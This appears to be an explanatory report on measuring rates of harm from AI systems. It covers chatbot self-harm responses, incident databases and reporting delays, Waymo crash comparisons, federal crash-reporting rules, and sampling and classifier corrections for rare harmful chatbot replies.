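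| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm (bad responses) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The harm rate changes by a factor of 1.7/3, a fall of about 44%. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7.) Because exposure rises and the harm rate falls, the case is classified as "Mitigating".

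The yearly totals don't show that harm rose and then fell within 2025. The same inputs imply roughly 600,000 bad conversations in July, when the failure share was 60% and the number of users was much larger, and about 130,000 in December. The finding that total harm rose in 2025 is correct on these assumptions, but by December the monthly figure was back to about its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method represents a spike followed by a fall as a steady change.

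The 58.6% weight their classifier gives "Mitigating" is easy to misread. To calculate it, they attached an uncertainty factor to each of the four estimates, 2 for the harm figures and 1.5 for the exposure figures, and then drew random values many times. Both factors are rough judgements. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means a 95% chance that the true number lies between 2 and 8 million.

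With those inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and barely moves in the rest. An extra step then reduces the weight given to the four categories when draws disagree about direction. It subtracts 14 from 82, which leaves the categories 68% of the weight, shared in the ratio 82 to 14. This gives the published 58.6% for "Mitigating" and 9.8% for "Escalating", and the remaining 31.6% becomes "Unclassifiable". The model's actual probability that the harm rate fell is therefore above 80%.

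### Testing the self-harm case

That probability means little unless the inputs are sound. The random draws treat errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, but the harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by a failure share. If the user numbers for a given year are 30% too high, both totals are 30% too high and the rate stays the same. The rate for 2024 is 0.60 because the researchers assumed a failure share of 60%. The rate for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. The whole fall therefore comes from OpenAI's test results, and the exposure estimate hardly affects it.

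Those results came from what OpenAI called "challenging" conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the same model update, says that OpenAI built the test sets in it around cases that existing models handled badly, and that error rates on them are "not representative of average production traffic". This refers to the addendum's own test sets, but very probably also applies to the figures that Mengesha and colleagues used. On the addendum's two self-harm tests, the August 2025 model failed 12.6% and 19.5% of the time, and the October model failed 6.7% and 11.0% of the time. The case study's failure rates for the two models were 20% and 8%.

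The total number of bad conversations depends heavily on how common the hard conversations are. Suppose they make up a tenth of all conversations about self-harm, and that in 2024 chatbots failed in 60% of the hard ones and 2% of the others. The overall failure rate would be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%, and the year's total would be about 310,000 bad conversations instead of 2.4 million. If the failure rate in hard conversations then fell to 33% in 2025, as in the case study, but the rate in the others rose from 2% to 5%, the overall rate would still be 7.8%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a test with only hard cases could not detect it.

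Extending OpenAI's figures to other companies is a further assumption. If rival products handled 35% of the conversations in 2025 and had not improved at all, the harm rate would still have fallen, but by much less, to about 0.43 instead of 0.33. Rivals may also have started from a different level. Most of the high-profile suicides linked to chatbots involve teenagers, who are heavy users of character platforms such as Character.AI, where the chatbot plays a persona and tends to agree with the user. OpenAI's figures don't cover those products. They also don't cover models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is a guess.

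Incident records are of little help here. The AI Incident Database has only two matching entries for 2024, and the method requires at least three in each period to show a trend. The database can also provide a lower bound, but even the highest estimate from it for 2025 is far below the 4 million.

OpenAI's models improved on these tests during 2025, so it is still quite plausible that ChatGPT became less likely to respond badly to suicidal users that year. But the figures 0.60 and 0.33 are best read as scores on a hard test, not as estimates of how many people got a bad response.

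### Late reports and media attention

For harms that reach the databases, the reporting probability is often the hardest term in the equation to estimate. One part of it, reporting delay, is fairly tractable. Counts for the most recent months are too low because some reports have yet to arrive.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, correct for this with nowcasting, a technique that health agencies use during epidemics. They measure how long past incidents took to surface, estimate what share of a recent month's incidents should have surfaced by now, and divide the count by that share. If 40% of incidents normally surface within a month and the database holds 10 for last month, the estimate is 25.

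Reporting delays vary a lot by subject. For self-driving cars, the curve fitted by Abraham and colleagues implies a median delay of about 17 days, but the mean was 170 days because some reports arrived very late. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) since 2021, the median was one day and the mean 17, and 97.7% of incidents were reported within four months. They capped the corrected count for the latest month at five times the raw count, so one extra news story can add five incidents to the estimate.

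The technique also assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, but a new reporting law or a change of editors could change how long reports take. It accounts only for incidents that are eventually reported.

Media attention is harder to deal with. It is a confounder, an outside factor that distorts a comparison, because it makes incidents more likely to be reported when people are worried about AI. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California's official records dropped to near zero, while self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose as coverage spiked. That rise was not statistically significant, but anyone who used the database count to judge the suspension would have estimated an increase in harm instead of a decrease.

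Abraham and colleagues tried to remove this effect for deepfakes by using Google searches for "deepfake" to measure attention. At the same date and level of exposure, a rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents. The estimate is very imprecise (p = 0.121). Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many, so the data are consistent with either a strong media effect or no effect.

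More data would narrow that interval, but adjusting for searches would still remove some of the real harm along with the effect of press attention. When fake sexual images of a celebrity spread, people search for the word because of a real harm, so searches rise with the harm. To separate attention from harm, a researcher would need something that changes press attention without changing the harm, such as a week in which an election pushes AI stories off the front page.

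### Stand-ins for exposure

Miles driven are a natural denominator for incident rates in self-driving cars. For most other uses of AI, researchers have to find a proxy that they hope rises and falls with the real exposure.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools, with each star losing half its value every 24 months because software goes out of date. The raw number of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after they adjusted for stars and searches, the main upward shift appeared in March 2022.

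The shift appeared whether the researchers set the half-life at 6, 12 or 24 months. This is a useful check on the half-life, but it can't show that stars track the number of deepfakes people make. People can star a tool without ever running it, or make thousands of videos with a commercial app that isn't on GitHub. If use moved from open tools to such apps, the proxy would stay flat as exposure grew, and the harm rate would seem to rise. The researchers say the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, rather than risk.

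*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, averages several proxies to limit the effect of a bad one. Its usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on AI models. Its incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawsuits. Between 2023 and 2025, the usage index grew about 19-fold and the incident index nearly fourfold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

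They then removed one or two of the data series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The size of the fall varied more. When they removed a single series, the 2025 ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, depending on the series. Individual pairs of series differ even more. Incidents in the AI Incident Database per dollar of business spending fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5%, but that figure covers only 2024 to 2025.

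The direction of the trend is robust to the choice of proxies, but the ratio still combines the harm rate with the probability that an incident is reported. If the share of incidents that anyone reports also fell by 80%, the harm rate did not change. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing, and that this outweighs the effect of media interest, which would make AI look safer than it is. They also point out that the company disclosures include harms that the companies prevented, and argue that this makes the decline an underestimate. That is true only if prevented harms are a growing share of the total, because a constant share cancels out of an index. Some of the usage series are also inflated by models that reason at length before they answer, because these models process far more text for the same task. This lowers the ratio.

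Even with perfect records, someone has to choose what to divide the number of harms by. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three candidates for AI in hospitals: every output of a model, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose 20 patients are harmed in a year with 1 million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 10,000 encounters. The harm rate is 20 per million outputs, 400 per million decisions or 2,000 per million encounters. If the hospital switches on a background tool that doubles the number of outputs without affecting anyone's care, the rate per output halves even though patients are no safer. For most purposes the decision seems the best unit, because that is where the AI system can affect treatment.

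### What unreported cases could change

When a quantity is unknown, an analyst can still calculate how much it could change the result. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends doing this with bounds that the economist Charles Manski developed for incomplete data. The paper doesn't work out an example, but suppose a hospital follows up 90% of the patients who used a chatbot and finds that 1% of them came to harm. The rate for all patients is 0.9% if none of the missing 10% came to harm, and 10.9% if all of them did. The interval is always as wide as the missing share, so for AI incidents, where nearly all cases may be missing, worst-case bounds barely narrow the range of possible rates.

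An analyst can narrow the range of possible trends by making an explicit assumption about reporting. The assumption only needs to limit how much the reporting probability could have changed. If the AI Incident Database captured between 1% and 2% of real incidents each year, the probability could at most have doubled or halved. The 55% rise in recorded incidents would then be consistent with anything from a 22% fall in real incidents to a tripling. If the probability changed by at most a fifth in either direction, real incidents must have risen by at least 29%.

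A small rise in the share of victims who complain can produce a large rise in complaints, even if the number of victims stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues use investment fraud complaints to the FBI as a proxy for scams involving deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 of these complaints in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. They also cite older survey research in which only about 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. At that rate, the 2024 complaints represent about a million victims. If 7.3% of victims complained in 2025, that year's complaints also represent about a million. A rise of 2.5 percentage points in the share of victims who complain would therefore account for the entire increase, and a few well-publicised cases might be enough to raise the share that much.

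A related tool, the E-value, concerns differences between groups of users. Srivastava and Sah give the formula:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio, the harm rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. Suppose users of one chatbot suffer twice as many dosing errors per conversation as users of another. Then RR is 2 and E is about 3.4. Perhaps the worse chatbot has more worried parents among its users. For that to explain the whole difference, parents would have to be at least 3.4 times as common among its users as among the other's, and at least 3.4 times as likely as other users to suffer an error. Company data showing that the two products have similar users would rule this explanation out. The E-value does not account for selective reporting. If journalists follow one company more closely than the other, the risk ratio itself is wrong.

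### The case for publishing usage data

Companies could supply exposure more easily than the other two factors in the identity. A chatbot company knows how many conversations users have with its systems, but there may be no one who knows how many people are harmed. OpenAI made the exposure estimate in the self-harm case possible by publishing a single percentage, 0.15%. Google had not published a similar figure for Gemini as of May 2026, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that Gemini's users resemble ChatGPT's.

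Useful disclosures would give the number of conversations on a sensitive topic by month and country, using a fixed definition. Santoro argues that health data should also be broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Otherwise the overall rate could improve while one group does worse.

In many settings, the records needed to calculate rates of harm do not exist yet. Most electronic health records do not mark the decisions that an AI system informed, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix this. Nearly all the largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but employers do not have to disclose when AI helps screen a candidate, and the vendors do not report volumes.

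Privacy is a more serious concern. To count conversations about suicide, a company has to run a classifier over its users' most sensitive messages, and a figure for a small town or a rare condition could identify individuals. Publishing only monthly national totals avoids identifying people, but the company still has to scan the messages. Companies that already do so for safety reasons could publish totals with little further loss of privacy, so the objection is stronger for companies that don't.

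Companies may also say that publishing usage figures helps their competitors. This argument is not very convincing for broad totals, since companies already announce user numbers when those numbers make them look good. It is more convincing for detailed breakdowns by product and customer, which a regulator could receive in confidence and publish in rounded form.

Even then, companies would still be hard to compare. OpenAI warned that small differences in how rare events are measured can greatly change the reported numbers. If one company counts only explicit statements of suicidal intent and another also counts expressions of hopelessness, the second will report more exposure and, for the same number of bad outcomes, a lower harm rate. Companies would need to use the same definition before they could be ranked.

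No company has usage logs to publish for deepfake tools that run on people's own computers, and attackers do not announce their failed attempts. For harms that are widespread or too private to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys alongside company data. Researchers can use a survey to ask people whether someone has used a deepfake against them, including people who never told the police or a journalist.

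## Self-driving cars as a test of incident counts

Self-driving cars are the main use of AI for which researchers can check incident counts against better data. For most other uses, no better data exist. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and report each year how many miles the cars drove themselves. A federal order has also required crash reports nationwide since 2021. Researchers can compare the cars with human drivers, because states keep police records of crashes and publish estimates of how far people drive. Exposure, harm rate and reporting probability, the three factors behind any incident count, are therefore all at least partly known.

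### News-based incidents and official collisions

Abraham and colleagues used California's records to test the AI Incident Database. They compared 75 self-driving incidents from the database, based on 565 news reports, with 793 official collision reports. From January 2019 to February 2025, the period both sources cover, the database had between zero and four new incidents a month, while California's records had up to 22 collisions.

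The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 that they have no linear relationship. News coverage can lag behind events, so the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The correlation was highest, at 0.199, when the database counts lagged the collision counts by two months. No shift produced a statistically significant correlation, so reporting delay does not seem to be the main reason for the mismatch.

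They then sorted each month into one of six "phases", modelled on those of an epidemic. The phase depends on how high the month's count is for that series and whether the count is rising. For example, a month without incidents is "No Evidenced Occurrence", and a rising trend is "Rapid Expansion". The two series received the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would give 9.7%, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.062.

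The 15.3% figure slightly understates the agreement between the two series. The database had no incidents in 46 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so those months could never match. Abraham and colleagues count 85 months in the overlap (the dates they give span only 74), so 15.3% is 13 months. The series therefore agreed in 13 of the 39 months where agreement was possible, or a third. This is still poor, since they would agree in roughly a fifth by chance.

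The researchers also ran an algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in the level of a series. It found three in the database and five in the official record, and only two of them coincide:

| Date of shift | AI Incident Database | California collisions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | | Yes |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | | Yes |
| October 2022 | Yes | |
| August 2023 | | Yes |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

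Abraham and colleagues think the missed shifts probably reflect changes to testing during the pandemic and Cruise's suspension of its robotaxi service in October 2023. The algorithm placed a break in Cruise's own collision reports in that same month.

The database was also a poor guide to policy. For 17 events, such as fatal crashes, new rules and suspensions, the researchers compared incident counts in the six months before and after. Only six of the 17 changes were in the expected direction, and none was statistically significant. The severity field they used did not help either. It rates national-security impact, and even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 were not in its top class.

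Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of database incidents was flat, but incidents per million autonomous miles fell by 0.023 a month. Over four years that would be a drop of about 1.1, from an average of 1.67. The trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and its implied 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.065 a month to a rise of about 0.02. Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, not more dangerous driving, accounts for the incidents, which is plausible but not established by these data.

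The mileage is also incomplete. The state reports add up to 23.4 million miles for all companies over the four years. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites company figures showing that Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, drove about 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024 alone. The state reports probably cover test driving but not Waymo's commercial service. If so, the rate per mile fell faster than estimated. But some of the database incidents happened outside California, so the incident count and the mileage do not cover quite the same area.

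The database may still be useful despite the weak correlation. California's record includes scrapes at walking pace, while a journalist usually needs an injury or at least a striking video to cover a crash. A database that captured every serious crash could still correlate weakly with a total made up mostly of scrapes. A fairer test would use only the collisions that injured someone.

The other is that the monthly counts are tiny. Suppose California had ten collisions in an average month, with a standard deviation of five, and each had the same 7% chance of entering the database. The database would be an unbiased sample, but the expected correlation would be only about 0.4, because chance would largely determine whether a month had no entries or two. The actual correlation is lower still. So there is good reason to ignore monthly changes in the database, but the test is much weaker evidence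 about whether a tenfold rise over several years would show up.

### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can't recover the phase from news-based incidents, but that a panel of informed experts could. They read the database entries themselves rather than convening a panel, and deliberately did not use company mileage or safety reports. They left out Tesla incidents because a human was supervising those cars, and assumed that no company makes its cars more dangerous over time, so that incidents follow miles driven. From the entries they picked three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a June 2022 crash that marked Cruise's arrival as a competitor, and the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's withdrawal. They argue that this method identified two of the most important shifts in the official record.

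Reading the articles adds something, since they name the company and the city and a monthly total does not. But the researchers already knew the industry's history, and the same paper analyses the official collisions, so it is unsurprising that they picked out Cruise. The dates also match only loosely, since June 2022 and October 2023 fall six and two months after their nearest shifts in California's record. A more serious problem is that the researchers assume cars never become more dangerous, when a safety indicator is supposed to find out whether they do. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment rather than in risk.

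A proper test would give the entries to experts who had not seen the official record, and would preferably use an industry whose history they did not know. They would write down the turning points they identified in the entries before seeing the collision record.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety page, Waymo compares its crash rates on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same places:

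| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The company produced these figures itself, using methods its researchers have published in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles.

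The researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Some neighbourhoods have far more crashes per mile than others, so they give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

A fair comparison also has to use the same unit for both crash rates. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and then hits a human-driven car, there has been one crash in 100 robotaxi miles. The robotaxi looks twice as dangerous, although each car crashed once per 100 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both robotaxis and human drivers. It leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or was never touched, because police data don't include such vehicles either.

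The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers varies by crash type. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. For front-to-rear collisions the figures are 169 and 88, a much smaller reduction. A robotaxi can more easily avoid running a red light than being hit by a driver who fails to brake behind it.

Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities, since the 32% is a national figure. An error in that estimate could shift the reduction by several percentage points but could hardly reverse it. The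 other two benchmarks have no such correction, so they probably understate Waymo's reduction slightly.

The uncertainty depends mostly on how many crashes Waymo has had, because the human data are so plentiful. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, while the benchmark predicts about 58. A Poisson calculation, the usual method for rare events, gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected number of crashes when 3 are observed. This corresponds to a reduction of about 85% to 99%. The interval accounts for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the benchmark.

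Deaths are even rarer, and Waymo does not yet report them separately. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. That is enough to detect only a very large difference.

The human benchmark has changed. After 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data* that Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human rate of 2.80. The reduction is about the same today, but both rates are higher. The early Waymo rate came from only about three crashes, so its rise may mean little. The benchmark rose by about a third, presumably because the service spread to other areas and the researchers began weighting by neighbourhood. Today's Waymo rate is 76% below the old benchmark, but that benchmark no longer reflects where the cars drive.

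### Independent checks and criticisms

Teoh and colleagues work mainly at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. To account for unreported crashes, they removed from the robotaxi total the crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than adding missing crashes to the human total.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that happened on private property, involved a human driving or were not really crashes left 736. The researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%). Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower (95% interval 60%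 to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

Two groups with different methods and interests both found a large reduction, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. Their results differ more for individual cities. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 3% above the human rate in Austin, where they had little data. For injury crashes in San Francisco, their figures imply a 76% reduction, while Waymo reports 90%.

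Much of that gap comes from the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is probably geography, since Teoh's figure covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars work. Waymo's choice seems better, because a robotaxi in the city centre should be compared with people who drive there. But benchmarks can differ fivefold, which is a reason for caution about any single city's percentage. Waymo publishes the data behind its weighting, so outsiders can redo it.

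A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside who could be injured. This was the case in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers all operators of driverless cars, found that 28% of driverless-car crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% when someone was inside the driverless car and 66% for human-driven vehicles. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in severity. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, its 82% reduction would still be about 72%. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not its car is empty. The airbag reply is stronger, because crashes with airbag deployment also show an 82% reduction.

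The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues note that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo can partly answer the related objection that its cars do better simply because they are newer. In a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, its injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than those for recent human-driven models.

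Even the outside studies rely on mileage and crash descriptions supplied by Waymo, and the wording of those descriptions can affect a study's findings. Jang had an AI model code the descriptions and compared its coding with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the self-driving car had hit the other party, but the model identified this from the company's text in only 7. Waymo points out that reporting is a legal duty and that the regulator can investigate discrepancies. That is a reasonable defence of the injury counts, but a weaker one of the descriptions.

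We can't tell from this how safe other operators are, because they publish little or no mileage data. Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. But a company could have an unusual mix of crashes and its cars could still crash too often.

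### The federal order and its changing thresholds

The federal reports come from a Standing General Order that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, first issued in 2021 to find defects in automated vehicles. It covers self-driving systems and also "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Companies must report certain crashes if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed which crashes count from 16 June 2025:

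| Most serious feature of the crash | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Both kinds of system | Both kinds of system |
| A vehicle towed away | Both kinds of system | Self-driving only |
| Damage above $1,000 | Self-driving only | Self-driving only |
| Lesser damage, self-driving car hits something or crashes alone | Self-driving only | Self-driving only |
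| Lesser damage, another vehicle hits the self-driving car | Self-driving only | Not reportable |

The last row matters most for self-driving cars. In the IIHS sample, the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in only 68 of 736 crashes, so light knocks from other drivers probably made up much of the old series. Suppose they were half of a company's 100 monthly reports. Its count would fall to 50 in July 2025 even if just as many crashes occurred, and a software update released that June would appear to have halved them. The amendment also lowered the number of records by ending most double reporting, under which Cruise and its owner General Motors had each filed a report on the same crash.

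An analyst can make the two periods comparable by applying the new rule to the old reports, or by counting only outcomes that were reportable throughout, such as airbag deployments. Minor injuries may not have been reportable throughout. Waymo states that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but under the wording of the 2025 order, a light rear-end crash that leaves a passenger with a sore neck may not have to be reported if nobody goes to hospital and the damage is small. Such cases are probably few, but omitting them would slightly lower Waymo's injury rate.

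Despite the narrower rule, NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* forecast about 5,425 reportable self-driving crashes a year, compared with the 977 incidents that Teoh and colleagues found in three and a half years. Waymo alone drove more than four times as many driverless miles from January 2025 to June 2026 as in all the years before. But the order does not require companies to report mileage, so the federal data can't show how much of the growth comes from more driving. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) sensibly argues that such reports are useful for spotting incidents but not for ranking systems. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location.

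Individual fields can also be misleading. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered "Remote". Jang found that selecting "None" to find driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and one other. Towing is a poor sign of severity because fleets collect any car that can't resume driving by itself. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

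For driver assistance, the larger problem is that manufacturers have to report only the crashes they learn about. Consumer Reports (2026) cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when federal investigators called. Its cars sent back data for internal evaluation, but the system was not designed to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to make companies look for crashes whenever they have the technical means, but in May 2026 the agency left its reporting order unchanged. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. Ranking driver-assistance systems by crash reports would therefore favour the companies that detect the smallest share of their crashes.

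## Measuring rare harm in a service's own traffic

A chatbot company has a record of most of its users' conversations, so it can draw a random sample, count the harmful replies and scale up. Suppose people ask a chatbot for a painkiller dose 10 million times a year, and 5 of 50,000 sampled replies to those questions recommend a dangerous amount. The estimate is 1,000 dangerous replies a year, even if no one complains.

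Labeling a sample of a chatbot's replies gives an estimate of how many replies are harmful, not of how many people were hurt. The estimate is hard to get right because the sample may contain very few harmful replies and the people or models that label the replies make mistakes.

### YouTube's violative view rate

Content platforms published estimates of this kind before ChatGPT existed. Since 2018, YouTube has reported how many videos it removes, but that number rises both when users upload more bad videos and when YouTube gets better at catching them. In 2021, *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* announced another measure, the estimated share of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the share they judge to be violations,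 leaving out spam. Because the unit is a view, a video that breaks the rules counts more the more it is watched.

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) reports a rate of 0.18%, or 18 views in 10,000, for the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. (Its conclusion mistakenly gives the rate as 0.01%, which is apparently the margin of error.) Barnett, a statistician at MIT, found the method sound, but Google paid for the review, and he did not see the underlying data or assess how well the reviewers judged videos. The margin of error covers only chance variation from sampling. If reviewers overlooked a third of all violations, the published rate would be a third too low, and the margin of error would still look just as small.

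A chatbot company can copy most of this method, but labelling is harder. One judgement about a video covers everyone who watches it, whereas nearly every chatbot reply is new and part of a private conversation. Companies therefore use a classifier or a language model to label most replies and have people check only some of them. The harms are also rarer. Of 20 kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked in one ChatGPT model, 14 occurred in fewer than 50 of every 100,000 replies.

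### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a company checks 10,000 random conversations and finds nothing harmful. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that all n conversations in a sample are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A clean sample of 10,000 is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that could mean 3,000 harmful ones. To show the rate is below one in a million, the company would need 3 million clean conversations.

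Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same rule to samples of 100,000 conversations, where a failure must occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Measuring a failure's rate takes much more data than detecting the failure. An estimate accurate to within about 20% needs roughly 100 harmful cases, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000 the sample must contain about a million conversations.

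The bound also holds only if the checker recognises every harmful conversation. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Correcting for classifier errors

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. The flagged rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

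flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Only 8% of the 1,090 flagged conversations are harmful, and the flagged rate is 11 times the true rate. If the company halved the number of harmful conversations, flags would fall by only 4%.

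The formula gives the true rate here, since (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. But this works only if the company knows the specificity almost exactly. If the company uses 99.9% when the real specificity is 99.89%, the corrected rate is 2.1 in 10,000, more than double the true rate. If the real specificity is 99.91%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. To measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 380,000 harmless conversations.

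False alarms can also inflate estimates of more common events. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of users without such signs, about two-thirds of the users counted in that estimate would be false alarms.

Reviewers could remove the false alarms by reading all 1,090 flagged conversations and picking out the 90 harmful ones. They would still not know about the 10 that the classifier missed among almost a million unflagged conversations. If they read 10,000 of those and found no harmful ones, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would still be about 300 missed cases.

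### Oversampling and reweighting

YouTube reduces this uncertainty by sampling some views more heavily than others. A classifier gives each video a risk score, and YouTube sorts views into four risk groups plus one for videos without a score. It samples a larger fraction of the views in the risky groups and has people review all the sampled videos. Barnett works through a made-up population that resembles YouTube's, with 4,000 sampled views a day:

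| Risk group | Share of all views | Violations in group | Views sampled | Violations expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

The sample would contain about 24 violations, or 0.6% of the 4,000 views. This is three times the true rate, because the sample has too many risky videos. To correct for that, the analyst multiplies the rate found in each group by the group's share of all views and adds up the results:

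0.8 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 1% + 0.01 × 5% + 0.04 × 0.25% = 0.2%

A plain random sample would need about 6,900 views to be as precise. The average of the daily estimates in this example over a quarter has a margin of error of about 0.011 percentage points, close to the one YouTube publishes.

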